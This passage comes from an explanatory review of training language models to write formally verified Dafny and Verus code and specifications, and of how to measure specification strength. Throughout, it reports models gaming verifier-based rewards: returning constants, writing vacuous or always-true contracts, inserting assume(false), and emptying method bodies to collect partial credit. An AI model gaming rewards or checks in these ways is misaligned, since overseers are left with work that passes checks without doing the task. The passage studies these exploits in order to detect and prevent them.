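| HumanEval | 162 | 102 | 63% | 96.3 |
| NumPy Simple | 58 | 26 | 45% | 96.1 |
| DafnyBench | 443 | 294 | 66% | 93.4 |
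| Verina | 157 | 96 | 61% | 92.9 |
| VerifiedCogen | 172 | 76 | 44% | 92.4 |
| BigNum | 62 | 50 | 81% | 85.2 |

APPS had the best published quality score, so anyone choosing training data by that score would have started with it, but it lost the largest share of its tasks. BigNum had the worst score and lost the smallest share. It scored badly because its tasks are near-copies of one another, which has no bearing on whether their contracts are strong.

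The filter rejected 71% of the APPS tasks, which is the closest the thesis comes to estimating how common the problem was. This estimate is rough because the figure includes tasks that were merely easy, and Tan reports no comparison of Claude's grades with human judgement.

Training the same 7B model on the filtered tasks went much worse. The mean reward on held-out tasks was 0.003 at the start, peaked at 0.247 at step 120 and fell to 0.097 by step 150. The training reward also fell over the same period, from 0.197 to 0.090, so overfitting doesn't explain the decline. Tan concludes that the new reward was harder to earn but more closely tied to real ability.

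Part of the difficulty is that GRPO learns nothing from a group with equal scores. Leaving partial credit aside, if the policy solves a task with probability p, the chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

This is about 99% for a task the policy solves half the time, but under 8% for one it solves once in a hundred attempts. Filtering left mostly tasks of the second kind. The same formula suggests that weak specifications can do more damage than their number implies. Early in training, the policy can barely produce a valid proof, and tasks whose specifications accept a constant are among the few it sometimes solves, so they supply a disproportionate share of the learning signal.

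### A larger model with four attempts

Tan then let the model retry when a program failed, up to four attempts in all. Each retry prompt contained the original task, the failed program and the verifier's error messages. Success on the first attempt earned a reward of 1, and each further attempt multiplied the reward by 0.75. Tan also added a penalty for tampering with the specification and switched to a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, which has 30 billion parameters.

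According to the abstract, multi-turn training on the filtered tasks "improves the verified pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%". These two figures come from different models and measure different things. The 9.7% is the 7B model's final mean reward, with one attempt per task and a reward of 0.1 for each program that built but did not verify. The mean would be the same if 97% of the programs had built and none had verified. The 31.1% is the share of tasks for which the 30B model produced a verified program within four attempts. It should be compared with the 5.4% that the same model achieved before training.

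| Run | Measure on held-out tasks | Before training | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, APPS tasks | Mean reward, one attempt | 0.022 | 0.581 | 0.539 |
| | Implied share verified | 0–2.2% | 53.4–58.1% | 48.8–53.9% |
| 7B, filtered tasks | Mean reward, one attempt | 0.003 | 0.247 | 0.097 |
| | Implied share verified | 0–0.3% | 16.3–24.7% | 0–9.7% |
| 30B, filtered tasks | Share verified within four attempts | 5.4% | 32.5% | 31.1% |

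The rise from 5.4% to 31.1% is a real gain, but little of it came from repairing failed programs. In 320 logged validation runs, the model verified 87 tasks on the first attempt and only 3 of the remaining 233 on later attempts. Part of the gain came from better formatting. The filtered tasks required answers in JSON, a structured text format, and the share of the model's validation answers that weren't valid JSON fell from about 70% at the start of training to 1–2% by the end.

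After a failure in training, the model often replaced its program with an empty or nearly empty answer. In one task it first wrote a sensible loop whose invariant Dafny couldn't prove. Its second answer was an empty method body, and its third and fourth contained nothing. More than half of the training runs that began with a failure followed this pattern. The empty method body still compiled and received a reward of 0.1, so the partial credit may have encouraged it. Real repairs were rare, but in a task about finding the maximum of an array, the fourth attempt split the invariant into two facts, that the array contains the value and that no element exceeds it, and the program verified.

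### Did filtering remove gaming or easy tasks?

Rewards may have fallen after filtering because the filter removed flawed specifications, easy tasks, or both. The filter graded difficulty and rejected easy tasks, so rewards would have fallen even if every original specification had been perfect. Trivial and leaky specifications also make tasks easy, so a grader would often mark the same task down on more than one criterion, and Tan doesn't report how many tasks failed each one. The switch to JSON and the wider range of sources could also have lowered the rewards.

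The filter very probably removed some opportunities for gaming. A grader that compares the cowbell contract with its description should detect that the contract mentions neither boxes nor cowbells. But Tan doesn't report looking for exploits in the programs written after filtering, and the filter allowed some leakage, so there is no evidence about how many remained. Keeping the easy tasks that have faithful specifications would be one way to find out. If a model trained on those tasks earned high rewards and its programs also passed the original test cases, the difficulty filter would have been unnecessary.

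Independent work gives some support to the view that much of the benchmark is easy. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AlgoVeri*, argue that its many rudimentary tasks inflate its success rates, which exceed 80% for Dafny. They had specialists write specifications by hand for 77 textbook algorithms, such as red-black trees and maximum flow, and the best Dafny results on these were around 40%.

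Even on harder tasks with carefully written specifications, however, some verified programs were not the ones intended. In Dafny, Gemini-3 Flash produced verified solutions for 43 of the 77 tasks (55.84%). Only 31 (40.26%) remained after a language model checked whether each solution implemented the algorithm the task named. Some models had inserted contradictory assumptions, which Tan's checks are designed to catch. Others had written a simpler algorithm than the one requested, such as a union-find structure (which keeps track of merging groups) without the step that makes it fast. Such a program still returns correct results, so the twelve rejected solutions can't all be counted as wrong. But Gemini-3 Flash had not been trained against these specifications, and a model in training would have had thousands of attempts at finding such shortcuts.

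Zhao and colleagues also tested some of their hardest specifications without relying on a model to judge them, by proving in Lean that removing any one clause would allow behaviour they did not want. These proofs show that every clause is necessary, but not whether a clause is missing. The cowbell contract would pass this test, because without `result >= 0` a program could return −1.

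## Training models to write specifications

Tan's model could not change its specifications. In two other experiments, the model writes the contract for a fixed program. It receives a Dafny program without its preconditions, postconditions and proof annotations, and has to add them so that the program verifies.

Such contracts matter because Dafny checks every call to a routine using only the routine's contract, not its code. Suppose a routine finds the largest element of an array, but its contract only requires the result to be at least as large as every element. A caller then can't prove that the result occurs in the array, even though the code guarantees it.

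A model that writes only specifications can write a vacuous contract such as `ensures true`, which earns full marks if the reward depends only on verification.

### Rewarding verification alone

In *Re:Form*, Chuanhao Yan and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory trained Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They reported a dataset of 20,000 Dafny programs, but the version they released under the team name Veri-Code has 17,500. Most of the programs are translations from Python, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the contracts. The models first learned Dafny by imitating 3,000 of these programs, then trained on another 4,500 using reinforcement learning with GRPO, generating four answers per program. The team used 512 more as a test set.

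The simplest reward gave credit for answers that compiled and for answers that verified. To measure quality separately, the team counted the contracts that were at least as strong as Claude's. Reinforcement learning raised the 3-billion-parameter model's share of answers that verified from 48.0% to 85.2%, but the share at least as strong as Claude's rose only from 26.6% to 30.7%. Assuming that a contract had to verify to count as strong, the share of verified contracts at least as strong as Claude's fell from 55% to 36%.

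The paper's text describes a steeper decline, in which the share of strong contracts kept falling as training went on. But its results table shows a small gain over the starting point at all five sizes. Both can be right if the share rose early and then fell, or if the table uses an earlier checkpoint.

This reward favours weak contracts because every clause is one more thing to prove. Deleting a postcondition that Dafny can't prove may turn a failure into a success, while adding a correct one to a program that already verifies earns nothing. The team saw the models drop clauses in this way, and also fill contracts with statements that are true of any program. In one example, the program creates a game board with nine cells. The model gave it fifteen postconditions, including these:

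```
ensures 500 <= 5000
ensures "abc" == "abc"
ensures 123 > 122
```

None of the fifteen mentions the board. Another contract, for a routine that rearranges arithmetic expressions, required every output item to be a number "or true". That condition always holds, but it looks like a claim about the output, and a search for `ensures true` would miss it.

### The subset reward

The team's remedy was an additional reward for contracts at least as strong as Claude's, which it called the reference or ground truth. Dafny itself makes the comparison. Let P be a precondition and Q a postcondition. The new contract has to pass two checks:

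- **Precondition check:** P_ref ⟹ P_new. The new contract must allow every input that the reference allows.
- **Postcondition check:** P_ref ⟹ (Q_new ⟹ Q_ref). On those inputs, any output that the new contract admits must also satisfy the reference.

The new precondition can therefore be weaker than the reference's but not stronger, and the new postcondition can be stronger but not weaker. The name "subset" comes from the second condition, because on the reference's inputs the new contract must allow a subset of the outputs that the reference allows.

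Suppose the reference specification for a sorting routine allows every list and requires the output to be a sorted permutation of the input. A model could try to earn the reward by writing `requires false`. No input satisfies this precondition, so the routine verifies with any postcondition, even `ensures false`. That postcondition passes the postcondition check because `false` implies any reference postcondition, but `requires false` fails the precondition check because the list [3, 1, 2] satisfies the reference's precondition and not `false`.

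If the model instead keeps the right precondition and writes `ensures true`, the precondition check passes. The postcondition check then tests whether every possible output is a sorted permutation of the input. The empty list is a counterexample for the input [3, 1, 2], so the contract earns no subset reward. It still earns the rewards for compiling and verifying, which the team left in place.

Adding the subset reward lowered the share of contracts that verified but raised the share that were at least as strong as the reference. Each cell in the table gives these two percentages in that order.

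| Parameters | Before reinforcement learning | Verification reward | With subset reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33.6 / 18.0 | 92.8 / 20.7 | 65.8 / 30.1 |
| 1.5B | 41.6 / 22.1 | 86.0 / 27.0 | 72.4 / 40.4 |
| 3B | 48.0 / 26.6 | 85.2 / 30.7 | 75.0 / 44.7 |
| 7B | 53.3 / 27.9 | 89.1 / 30.7 | 78.1 / 49.8 |
| 14B | 62.9 / 34.2 | 92.6 / 37.3 | 85.9 / 55.3 |

Trivial contracts also became rare. The team examined 115 failures of a 3B model trained with the subset reward and found only four trivial contracts, three of them `ensures true`. Another 60 were meaningful but too weak, and Dafny couldn't verify the other 51. Most of these failures look like ordinary difficulty in writing strong contracts.

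The team built a benchmark called DafnyComp to test the models on programs unlike their training data. Claude 4 combined functions from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises, into programs whose functions call one another. The pipeline translated these into Dafny and kept those that verified. On 300 of them, the 14B model produced a verified answer 14.0% of the time, compared with 8.3% before reinforcement learning and 2.7% for the Claude model that had annotated the training data.

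The team also looked for contracts that went beyond anything the model could write before reinforcement learning. It counted a postcondition as novel if it ruled out outputs that the postconditions from 128 earlier attempts, taken together, still allowed. A model could make a postcondition seem novel by copying its precondition into it. To prevent this, the team added the new precondition to both sides of the comparison. With this correction and 128 attempts per program, the main model produced a novel postcondition for about 8% of programs, and a variant trained without the verification reward did so for more than 17%.

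One published example shows both the gain and a possible gap in the check. The program searches an n-by-n grid for a princess, marked "p", and returns her position, or (−1, −1) if she isn't there. Claude's reference allows only grids that contain a princess. The model trained on verification alone required only that each coordinate lie between −1 and n − 1, so a program that always returned (−1, −1) would meet its contract. The model trained with the subset reward also covered grids without a princess. Its contract requires that no cell contain her if the result is (−1, −1), and that the cell at the returned position contain her if neither coordinate is −1.

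The paper presents this last contract as strictly stronger than the reference. But as printed, it allows results such as (−1, 5), which the reference forbids, so the postcondition check should fail. The team runs the comparison inside the program, which never returns such a result, so the verifier may have used the code to rule it out. If so, some contracts weaker than their reference could pass.

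### When the reference is weak

The process Claude used to write the references could itself produce weak contracts. When verification failed, the pipeline returned the error messages and asked for a correction, up to ten times, until Dafny accepted the program. Removing the clause that failed is an easy way to get a program accepted. The team chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it successfully converted 55 of 100 trial programs, more than any other model they tried, but a conversion can count as successful even if its contract is weak.

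If the reference is `ensures true`, every postcondition passes the postcondition check. If the reference for a sorting routine requires only a sorted output, a contract with just that clause and one that also has the permutation clause both get the full reward, and GRPO gives them the same advantage. The model may still write the stronger contract, as it did for part of the princess task, but the reward doesn't encourage it to. An over-strong precondition in the reference has a similar effect, because the model gets no extra reward for covering the inputs that the reference excludes.

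In one example from Huang and colleagues' SpecRL experiments, a routine called `findItem` searches a list for a name and returns true or false. Its reference requires that if the result is true, the name is in the list, but it allows the routine to return false even when the name is there. A model trained with a reward like the subset reward added that if the first item has the right name, the result must be true. The resulting specification was stronger than the reference and earned full marks, but it still allowed the routine to return false when the name appeared only later in the list.

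Hand-written references aren't a complete solution either. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier analysis that found that 10% of the expert-written specifications in one Dafny dataset were wrong. The paper's own review found errors or ambiguities in another 18%.

### Testing contracts with impossible outputs

SpecRL scores a contract by testing it on input-output pairs that the program can't produce, which Huang and colleagues call spectests. This scoring doesn't need a reference. A language model suggests inputs, normally five per routine, and the pipeline runs the routine on each to get the real output. The language model then suggests about three wrong outputs for each input. Since the program is deterministic, it can't produce any of these for that input. The more of these pairs a contract rejects, the closer it is likely to be to a complete specification,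 which allows only what the program does.

Their example is a routine that returns the largest element of an array of natural numbers, or −1 if the array is empty. A weak contract might be:

```
requires a.Length > 0
ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < a.Length ==> m >= a[i]
```

Here m is the result. A stronger contract drops the precondition, keeps this postcondition and adds that for a nonempty array, m must be one of the elements. Both verify once the model has added suitable loop invariants. Four spectests separate them:

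| Input | Real output | Changed output | Weak contract | Stronger contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 | admits | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | admits | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| [] | −1 | 99 | admits | admits |

The weak contract accepts 14 and 100 because both are at least as large as every element. It accepts 99 for the empty array because its precondition excludes that input. It therefore scores 1/4. The stronger contract rejects 14 and 100 because neither is in the array, and scores 3/4. It allows empty arrays but places no condition on their result. Adding a clause that requires −1 for empty arrays raises the score to 4/4.

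The full reward has four parts. The model gets 0.05 if its answer contains usable Dafny code, 0.15 if the code compiles, 0.30 if it verifies, and up to 0.50 in proportion to the spectests it rejects. The weak contract therefore scores 0.625, the stronger one 0.875 and the complete one 1. A reward for verification alone would give all three the same score. The subset reward would do the same if the weak contract were the reference.

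A model could game the first three parts of the reward. A contract with `ensures true` would verify and earn 0.50 without rejecting any spectests, while a serious attempt that compiled but didn't verify would earn 0.20. Huang and colleagues therefore give a reward of zero to trivial clauses such as `ensures true` and `requires false`. They don't explain how they recognise a trivial clause. A filter that only matched those two phrases would miss `ensures 500 <= 5000`, which would also earn 0.50.

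The model also gets no reward if it uses `assume` or changes the program. It could change the program because it writes out the whole program again along with its annotations. *Spec-Harness* (2026), which studies contracts for Java, criticises existing methods for not checking whether the model has altered the code to fit its specification.

On ten sample programs, proving that a contract rejects the spectests took about eight times as long as running them. But running them requires contracts that a computer can evaluate, and the pipeline must find a routine that it can run on its own. Only 4,663 of 15,906 verified Python translations passed these and other filters. Building 58,256 spectests for the programs in all three of the study's datasets cost about $250.

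### Results and ablations

Huang and colleagues started from the models that the Re:Form team had released before reinforcement learning, in four sizes up to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model once with spectests and once with a reward based on references, then tested it on 232 programs from DafnyComp. For the 7B model, they report relative gains of 49.96% in verification and 26.46% in completeness. The absolute results, with eight attempts per program, are more modest:

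| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Reference-based reward | SpecRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs verified | 11.21% (26) | 14.22% (33) | 16.81% (39) |
| Spectests rejected | 21.35% | 19.98% | 27.00% |
| At least as strong as the reference | 6.47% (15) | 7.76% (18) | 9.05% (21) |

The 49.96% gain amounts to 13 more programs out of 232. SpecRL verified six more programs than the reference-based reward and matched the reference on three more. These are small numbers, but SpecRL also rejected more spectests than the reference-based reward at all four model sizes. The comparison with the reference is useful because SpecRL wasn't trained on it. Rejecting more spectests is less surprising, since SpecRL rewards it.

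The contracts reject a higher share of spectests than the share of programs Dafny verifies, so the completeness score must include contracts that Dafny could not prove. Some of these may describe the program incorrectly. In the extreme case, `ensures false` rejects every spectest along with every real output. SpecRL prevents this during training by counting spectests only after verification.

An ablation on the 1.5B model, which removed one part of the reward at a time, confirms that this order matters. With one attempt per program, the full method verified 4.42% of programs and rejected 22.24% of spectests. Without the spectest reward, the rejection rate fell to 19.11%, because rewarding verification alone encourages contracts that are too weak. Without the verification step, the rejection rate rose to 29.42%, but the share of programs that verified fell below the 1.72% measured before reinforcement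 learning, because the model had learned to write contracts that were too strong for Dafny to prove.

Other projects have used deliberate errors to select or reward specifications. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) chooses training examples by introducing faults into programs and measuring how many a specification exposes. *TLA-Prover* (2026), which concerns a language for describing systems, changes the specification's invariant and requires a model checker to find a counterexample to the altered version. This is a weaker test of completeness. If a counter starts at 0 and only goes up, the invariant "the counter is at least 0" passes, because changing it to "greater than 0" makes it false. Yet the original invariant would also allow the counter to jump randomly between non-negative values.

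### Contracts that describe bugs

Both experiments take the program as given. A contract can therefore earn the full reward and still be wrong about what the programmer wanted. A faulty absolute-value routine from *Re:Form* makes this concrete:

```
method Abs(x: int) returns (y: int)
{
  if x > 0 { y := x; } else { y := x; }
}
```

The second branch should return −x. Suppose SpecRL runs this routine on −3. It records −3 as the real output and could choose 3 as the changed one. The right answer has then become a spectest, and the reward favours contracts that reject it. With this as the only spectest, three possible contracts would score as follows:

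| Postcondition | Verifies | Rejects 3 for input −3 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| y ≥ 0, and y is x or −x | no | not tested | 0.20 |
| y is x or −x | yes | no | 0.50 |
| y = x | yes | yes | 1.00 |

The intended contract scores lowest, and the one that describes the bug exactly scores highest. A reference written by Claude for the same program wouldn't help, because the pipeline kept only references that verified. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their measures show how tightly a specification fits the implementation and can't recover an intention that isn't reflected in the code.

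A trained model may write the intended contract instead of describing the bug. Re:Form tested its model on six small programs with hidden assumptions or errors, including the faulty `Abs`. The model wrote the intended contract for `Abs`, and Dafny rejected the program. The same happened with a routine called `Max` that always returned its first argument. The model presumably relied on the names, since nothing in the code suggests these contracts. If most of its training programs were correct, names and behaviour would usually have agreed, so training would have done little to discourage this. Six examples are too few to show how often it happens, and a training set with many faulty programs would reward following the code instead of the name.

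Another of the six examples is less reassuring than the paper suggests. The routine divides 100 by x, and the model's precondition correctly requires x to be nonzero. But it also requires x to divide 100 exactly, which excludes inputs such as 3 that the program can handle. The postcondition, y = 100 / x, repeats the line of code. Such a contract can be complete, but it doesn't independently explain what the routine is for.

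Experiments with tests show the same tendency to follow the code. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, gave four language models correct and faulty code from 24 Java projects and asked them to judge or write the expected results of tests. The models mostly captured what the code did rather than what it should have done. They performed up to 15.4% better when the tests had developer-chosen names instead of automatically generated ones, which fits how the Re:Form model behaved on `Abs` and `Max`. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites a follow-up study in which writing tests from faulty code reduced the share of faults they detected from 25% to about 14%.

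Those experiments used models that are now old, but researchers still guard against the problem. *Bug Finding With Agentic Symbolic Execution* (2026) uses contracts written by language models to search large applications for bugs. Partly because of this problem, it audits every finding and requires an input that triggers the bug.

Even with a better measure of completeness, a contract can pass by matching faulty code. Zeng and colleagues replace the finite set of spectests with a proof that the contract allows exactly what the code does, so the contract y = x would pass for the faulty `Abs`. They therefore add a step in which a model translates the contract back into ordinary language and the user checks the translation against the request.

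Completeness can also be the wrong aim when the program is correct. Suppose the author of the routine that sorts customer records by surname doesn't care which of the two Smiths comes first. The program always puts them in a particular order, so a spectest can swap them. A contract that only requires the records to be in order by surname accepts the swapped pair and loses reward, even though it states everything the author wanted. The highest-scoring contract would also fix the order of the Smiths. If a developer later used that contract to train a model to write sorting routines, the verifier would reject good programs that ordered ties differently.

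*Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) considers specifications inferred from code suitable when the implementation is trusted, as it might be for a library that has worked for years. When a language model has just written the code, the specification needs another source, such as the user's original request.

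## Self-play on specifications proposed by a model

Training against a verifier requires many specifications, and people have written few. Poesia, Henniger and colleagues (2026) note in *Formal Disco* that the largest public dataset of human-written Dafny programs has fewer than 800 files. Self-play addresses the shortage by having a model write its own practice problems. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf and colleagues, 2025) tries this with Verus, a verifier for Rust programs whose contracts use `requires` and `ensures` much as Dafny's do. A proposer writes specifications, a solver writes programs and proof annotations to meet them, and the solver then trains on the programs that verify. The training loop itself can therefore produce a weak specification, with no human author to notice it.

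### One round of the loop

The main experiment began with Dafny2Verus, a set of specifications that Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024), in *AlphaVerus*, produced by having a Llama model translate Dafny programs into Verus. The solver was Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters. One round works as follows:

1. The solver attempts each specification in the pool ten times, and its success rate determines a difficulty label. With thresholds at 0.8 and 0.2, a specification is easy if nearly every attempt verifies, hard if very few do, medium in between, and impossible if none does.
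2. The proposer gets a prompt with twelve labelled specifications, three from each class, and a target difficulty. The prompt asks for a new specification of that difficulty, for example by making an easy one harder. A quarter of the requests go to each class.
3. Verus discards proposals that don't compile.
4. The solver attempts each remaining proposal ten times, and Verus checks the results.
5. For each specification with at least one verified program, one such program goes into the training set, and the solver learns to imitate it.

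This is expert iteration, which ignores failed programs, whereas GRPO makes them less likely. Keeping one program per specification stops easy problems from dominating the training set, because a specification solved ten times out of ten contributes no more than one solved once. The proposer changes only through the examples and labels in its prompt, not through a reward.

### Why soundness matters more in self-play

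A self-play system trains on its own output, so a wrong program that passes the check becomes training data for the next round. Suppose 5% of a weak solver's programs are right, and a test suite passes all of those and 5% of the wrong ones. Of every 1,000 programs, 50 right ones and about 48 wrong ones pass, so almost half of the training data is wrong. The next solver learns to imitate those mistakes and may produce more programs that exploit the same gaps in the tests. Generating more programs doesn't reduce the share of wrong ones in the training data, because right and wrong programs increase in the same proportion.

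In an example from Wilf and colleagues, a program that should recognise prime numbers only compares its input with 3, and passes because 3 is the only test case. A sound verifier with a specification of primality would reject that program however many times the solver submitted it. Every program in the training set therefore meets its specification on every allowed input, even when the solver is poor and the problems are new. Neither tests nor a vote among the solver's own answers can guarantee this. For this reason, Wilf and colleagues call verification "a sound, non-exploitable training signal".

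### What the experiments measured

The table gives pass@1, the percentage of benchmark specifications that the model satisfies in a single attempt. MBPP and HumanEval are collections of short programming tasks for which people have written Verus specifications. In the first two rows, the loop started from Dafny2Verus, and the solver was then tested on these benchmarks. In the last three, the loop started from the benchmark's own specifications, without their solutions.

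| Starting specifications → test | AlphaVerus | Expert iteration, no proposed problems | Propose, Solve, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny2Verus → MBPP | 6.48 | 10.99 | 25.25 |
| Dafny2Verus → HumanEval | 7.24 | 10.99 | 16.18 |
| Dafny2Verus → Dafny2Verus | 24.06 | 34.46 | 65.63 |
| MBPP → MBPP | 6.48 | 3.83 | 36.78 |
| HumanEval → HumanEval | 7.24 | 5.56 | 19.07 |

The gain of up to 9.6 times reported in the abstract comes from the fourth row, where expert iteration without proposed problems did worse than AlphaVerus, which only prompts a model with examples. The first two rows are better evidence of a general skill. Raising the number of proposals per round from 4,000 to 32,000 improved the transfer result on MBPP from 21.8% to 32.0%, but left it at about 14% on HumanEval.

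Wilf and colleagues then removed one component at a time, again starting from Dafny2Verus:

| Version | Dafny2Verus | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 65.63 | 25.25 | 16.18 |
| No verification of solutions | 31.82 | 11.31 | 7.75 |
| No difficulty labels | 60.16 | 23.03 | 13.83 |
| Same prompt examples every round | 54.95 | 20.28 | 14.25 |

Without verification, the solver trained on everything it wrote, and its scores fell by more than half. They were close to or below those of expert iteration without proposed problems (34.46, 10.99 and 10.99), so the proposed problems were useful only with the filter. This is strong evidence that some filter is necessary, but it doesn't show that proofs work better than tests, which is the argument for self-play with a verifier. To support that, another run would have to filter the same programs with unit tests.

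The gains on MBPP and HumanEval show that the proposed specifications were not mostly worthless. A solver that had practised only on vacuous contracts would be unlikely to more than double its score on contracts written by people. But the score counts only programs that verify. As with Tan's APPS tasks, running the original unit tests would show whether any verified programs exploit a weak benchmark specification.

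### What the filter on specifications checks

An appendix to *Propose, Solve, Verify* defines a verifier as sound for a problem if every program it accepts is an acceptable solution. In the appendix's example for tests, the problem is to recognise primes, and a program is acceptable if it does so. For formal verification, the problem is the specification itself, and any program that meets it is acceptable. The appendix thus judges tests against the intended meaning of the problem, but judges the verifier against the specification it is given. By that second standard a test suite is sound too, because the tests would define which programs are acceptable.

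The comparison still favours verification if the specification is faithful to the intended meaning, a condition that *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) states explicitly. In self-play, the proposer generates the specifications, so their quality depends on how the loop checks them.

To check a proposal, the loop adds a placeholder body and an attribute, `external_body`, that tells Verus to trust the contract without verifying the body. This establishes that the specification is syntactically valid. According to the appendix, it also establishes that the specification is "logically consistent", but a contract that requires the result to be both positive and negative would pass, because Verus never tries to prove that the body satisfies the contract. Wilf and colleagues treat the check as a way to save computing time. On average, 47.7% of the unique proposals passed, and skipping the check would have required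 2.1 times as much computation without changing performance.

Their example of a specification is a good one. It describes `max_element`, which takes a nonempty vector of 32-bit integers, and it requires the result to be at least as large as every element and to equal one of them. Together these clauses fix the output. If the proposer had omitted the second, the specification would still have passed the check, and the following program would meet it:

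```
fn max_element(v: &Vec<i32>) -> (m: i32)
    requires v.len() > 0,
    ensures forall|k: int| 0 <= k < v.len() ==> v[k] <= m,
{
    2147483647
}
```

The program returns the largest 32-bit integer for every input and needs no loop or invariant. Similarly, if a proposed sorting specification didn't require the output to be a permutation of the input, a program that always returns the empty list would satisfy it and enter the training set. Tan saw a trained model exploit this kind of gap in fixed specifications by returning a constant.

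No customer asked for `max_element`, so a wrong version harms only what the solver learns. The solver's training data would pair a name and a contract that plainly suggest finding a maximum with a program that doesn't read the vector. Imitating enough such pairs could teach the solver to look for the simplest program that verifies, and it would do the same with specifications that people care about.

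### Difficulty labels and weak specifications

Wilf and colleagues report no count of weak specifications among the proposals, so their effect has to be worked out from the design.

The labels measure only how often the solver succeeds, so a vacuous specification is labelled "easy", as is a faithful one for a function that adds two numbers. The loop doesn't penalise this label, since a quarter of all requests are for easy problems, and a vacuous specification fully meets such a request. Requests for harder problems do discourage vacuous specifications, but the requested difficulty only loosely controls how often the solver succeeds. Its mean success rate was 0.55 on proposals meant to be easy, 0.45 on medium ones and 0.36 on hard ones.

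Solve rates in the easy group had a standard deviation of 0.47, close to the maximum of just under 0.50 for rates between 0 and 1 with that mean. Nearly all of these specifications must therefore have been solved either almost every time or almost never. Those solved almost every time could be trivial contracts or simply small, familiar functions, and those almost never solved could be contradictory or simply too hard for a 3B model to prove.

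The rule of one program per specification limits the damage from weak specifications. Suppose a tenth of the proposals are so weak that every attempt verifies, while on the rest each attempt succeeds 5% of the time. If the loop kept every verified program, the weak tenth would supply 69% of the training data. Under the rule it supplies about 22%, still more than double its share of the proposals.

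However, the rule offers little protection when a specification is weak but looks difficult. Suppose a sorting contract omits the permutation clause, so a program that returns the empty list verifies. Out of 100 attempts, one is a real sort that verifies, two return the empty list, and the other 97 try to sort but have faulty code or incomplete proofs. The solver fails so often that the specification counts as hard or impossible. Two of the three programs that verify return the empty list, and the training set records them as solutions to a hard problem.

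Encouraging diversity doesn't guarantee complete specifications either. Poesia and colleagues found that the themes of generated programs collapse when all ideas come from the model, so they seed the generator with documentation from random software projects. They also train it to increase the entropy of features such as loop structure and the form of the specifications. This penalises repetition, since a million copies of one trivial program have zero entropy, but a varied collection of contracts that each lack one necessary clause could still score well.

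### Does the proposer have a reason to write exploitable specifications?

The proposer in *Propose, Solve, Verify* gets no reward when the solver succeeds, so training doesn't favour contracts that are easy to exploit, though the proposer may still write weak ones through lack of skill. This is an advantage over the Re:Form models, which could gain reward by writing weak contracts because they were rewarded for verification.

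AlphaVerus shows that such pressure can arise without any training, since the weights of its 70-billion-parameter Llama model never changed. In each round, the model translated Dafny programs, repaired failures using the verifier's messages, and added the successes to a pool of examples for later prompts. When Aggarwal and colleagues ran this loop on 100 programs without its final filter, one translation used `assume(false)` to get past the verifier. That translation became an example, and the model soon used the trick everywhere. After they blocked such statements, the model turned to trivial specifications and to settings that allow infinite loops.

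The proposer also learns from a growing pool of earlier output, so a vacuous contract can serve as an example for later ones. AlphaVerus kept whatever verified, which gave cheating translations an advantage at every step, but *Propose, Solve, Verify* draws its examples equally from four difficulty classes, so vacuous contracts have an advantage only within the easy class. They are therefore more likely to spread gradually than to come to dominate the pool. The seed specifications should slow that spread, because they had already been through AlphaVerus's filter.

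A trained proposer is more dangerous. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, studied one that writes mathematical theorems for a solver to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. The proposer received no reward for a theorem that the solver never proved, or for one among the easiest 30% of its batch. Otherwise the reward was 1 minus the solver's success rate. Vacuous statements earned nothing under this scheme, but the proposer's theorems got worse in another way. By the end of a long run, over 80% of them concluded with a string of alternatives joined by "or", and their conclusions had become long and convoluted. Lean's proof checks did not prevent this, because they don't test whether a theorem is worth proving.

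Bailey and colleagues prevented the collapse by multiplying the reward by a score from a second model, which judged whether each theorem was clearly stated and relevant to an unsolved target problem. Freezing the proposer worked less well, because the solver soon had nothing left to learn from its theorems. They think earlier work saw no such collapses partly because the runs were short. Theirs lasted about 200 rounds, whereas Wilf and colleagues' experiment on the number of rounds stopped at five.

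Rewarding a problem-setter for defeating the solver has a different weakness. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) warns that the setter can write invalid or underspecified problems, which seem hard because the solver can't match the stated answer. *CompassPlay* (2026) instead rewards a proposed problem when training on it would change the solver in a similar direction to training on trusted reference problems. If the reference problems are sound, this method might give little reward to a contract that teaches the solver to return constants.

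### Filtering the proposals

AlphaVerus's filter has three parts and could be adapted to self-play. Simple rules search for statements such as `assume(false)` and for trivial preconditions. A comparison model checks each translation against its Dafny source, which a newly invented specification doesn't have. An exploit model tries 32 times to satisfy the specification with something trivial, such as returning an empty array, and the pipeline discards the specification if any attempt verifies. Over all rounds, the exploit model produced 579 successful exploits, while 247 translations survived. Several exploits may target the same specification, so these figures don't give a rate, but they suggest that weak specifications were common before filtering.

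An exploit model would probably have caught the weakened `max_element`. Running it on every proposal would roughly quadruple the number of attempts, from 10 to 42. It would also discard some legitimate specifications whose correct solution is trivial, but this matters less in self-play because the proposer can write more.

A test that takes less compute would alter the program that the solver is about to train on. *P³* (2026), a later pipeline for verified code in Lean, changes working library code and rejects a specification that still accepts the changed behaviour. The self-play loop could replace 2147483647 with 2147483646 in the program above. Verus would reject the new version because a vector may contain the larger number, so the weak contract would pass the test. Spectests like those in SpecRL would work better, because the weak contract accepts both 4 and 5 as results for the vector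 [3, 1, 2].

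## Rule learning under a weak checker and a strict one

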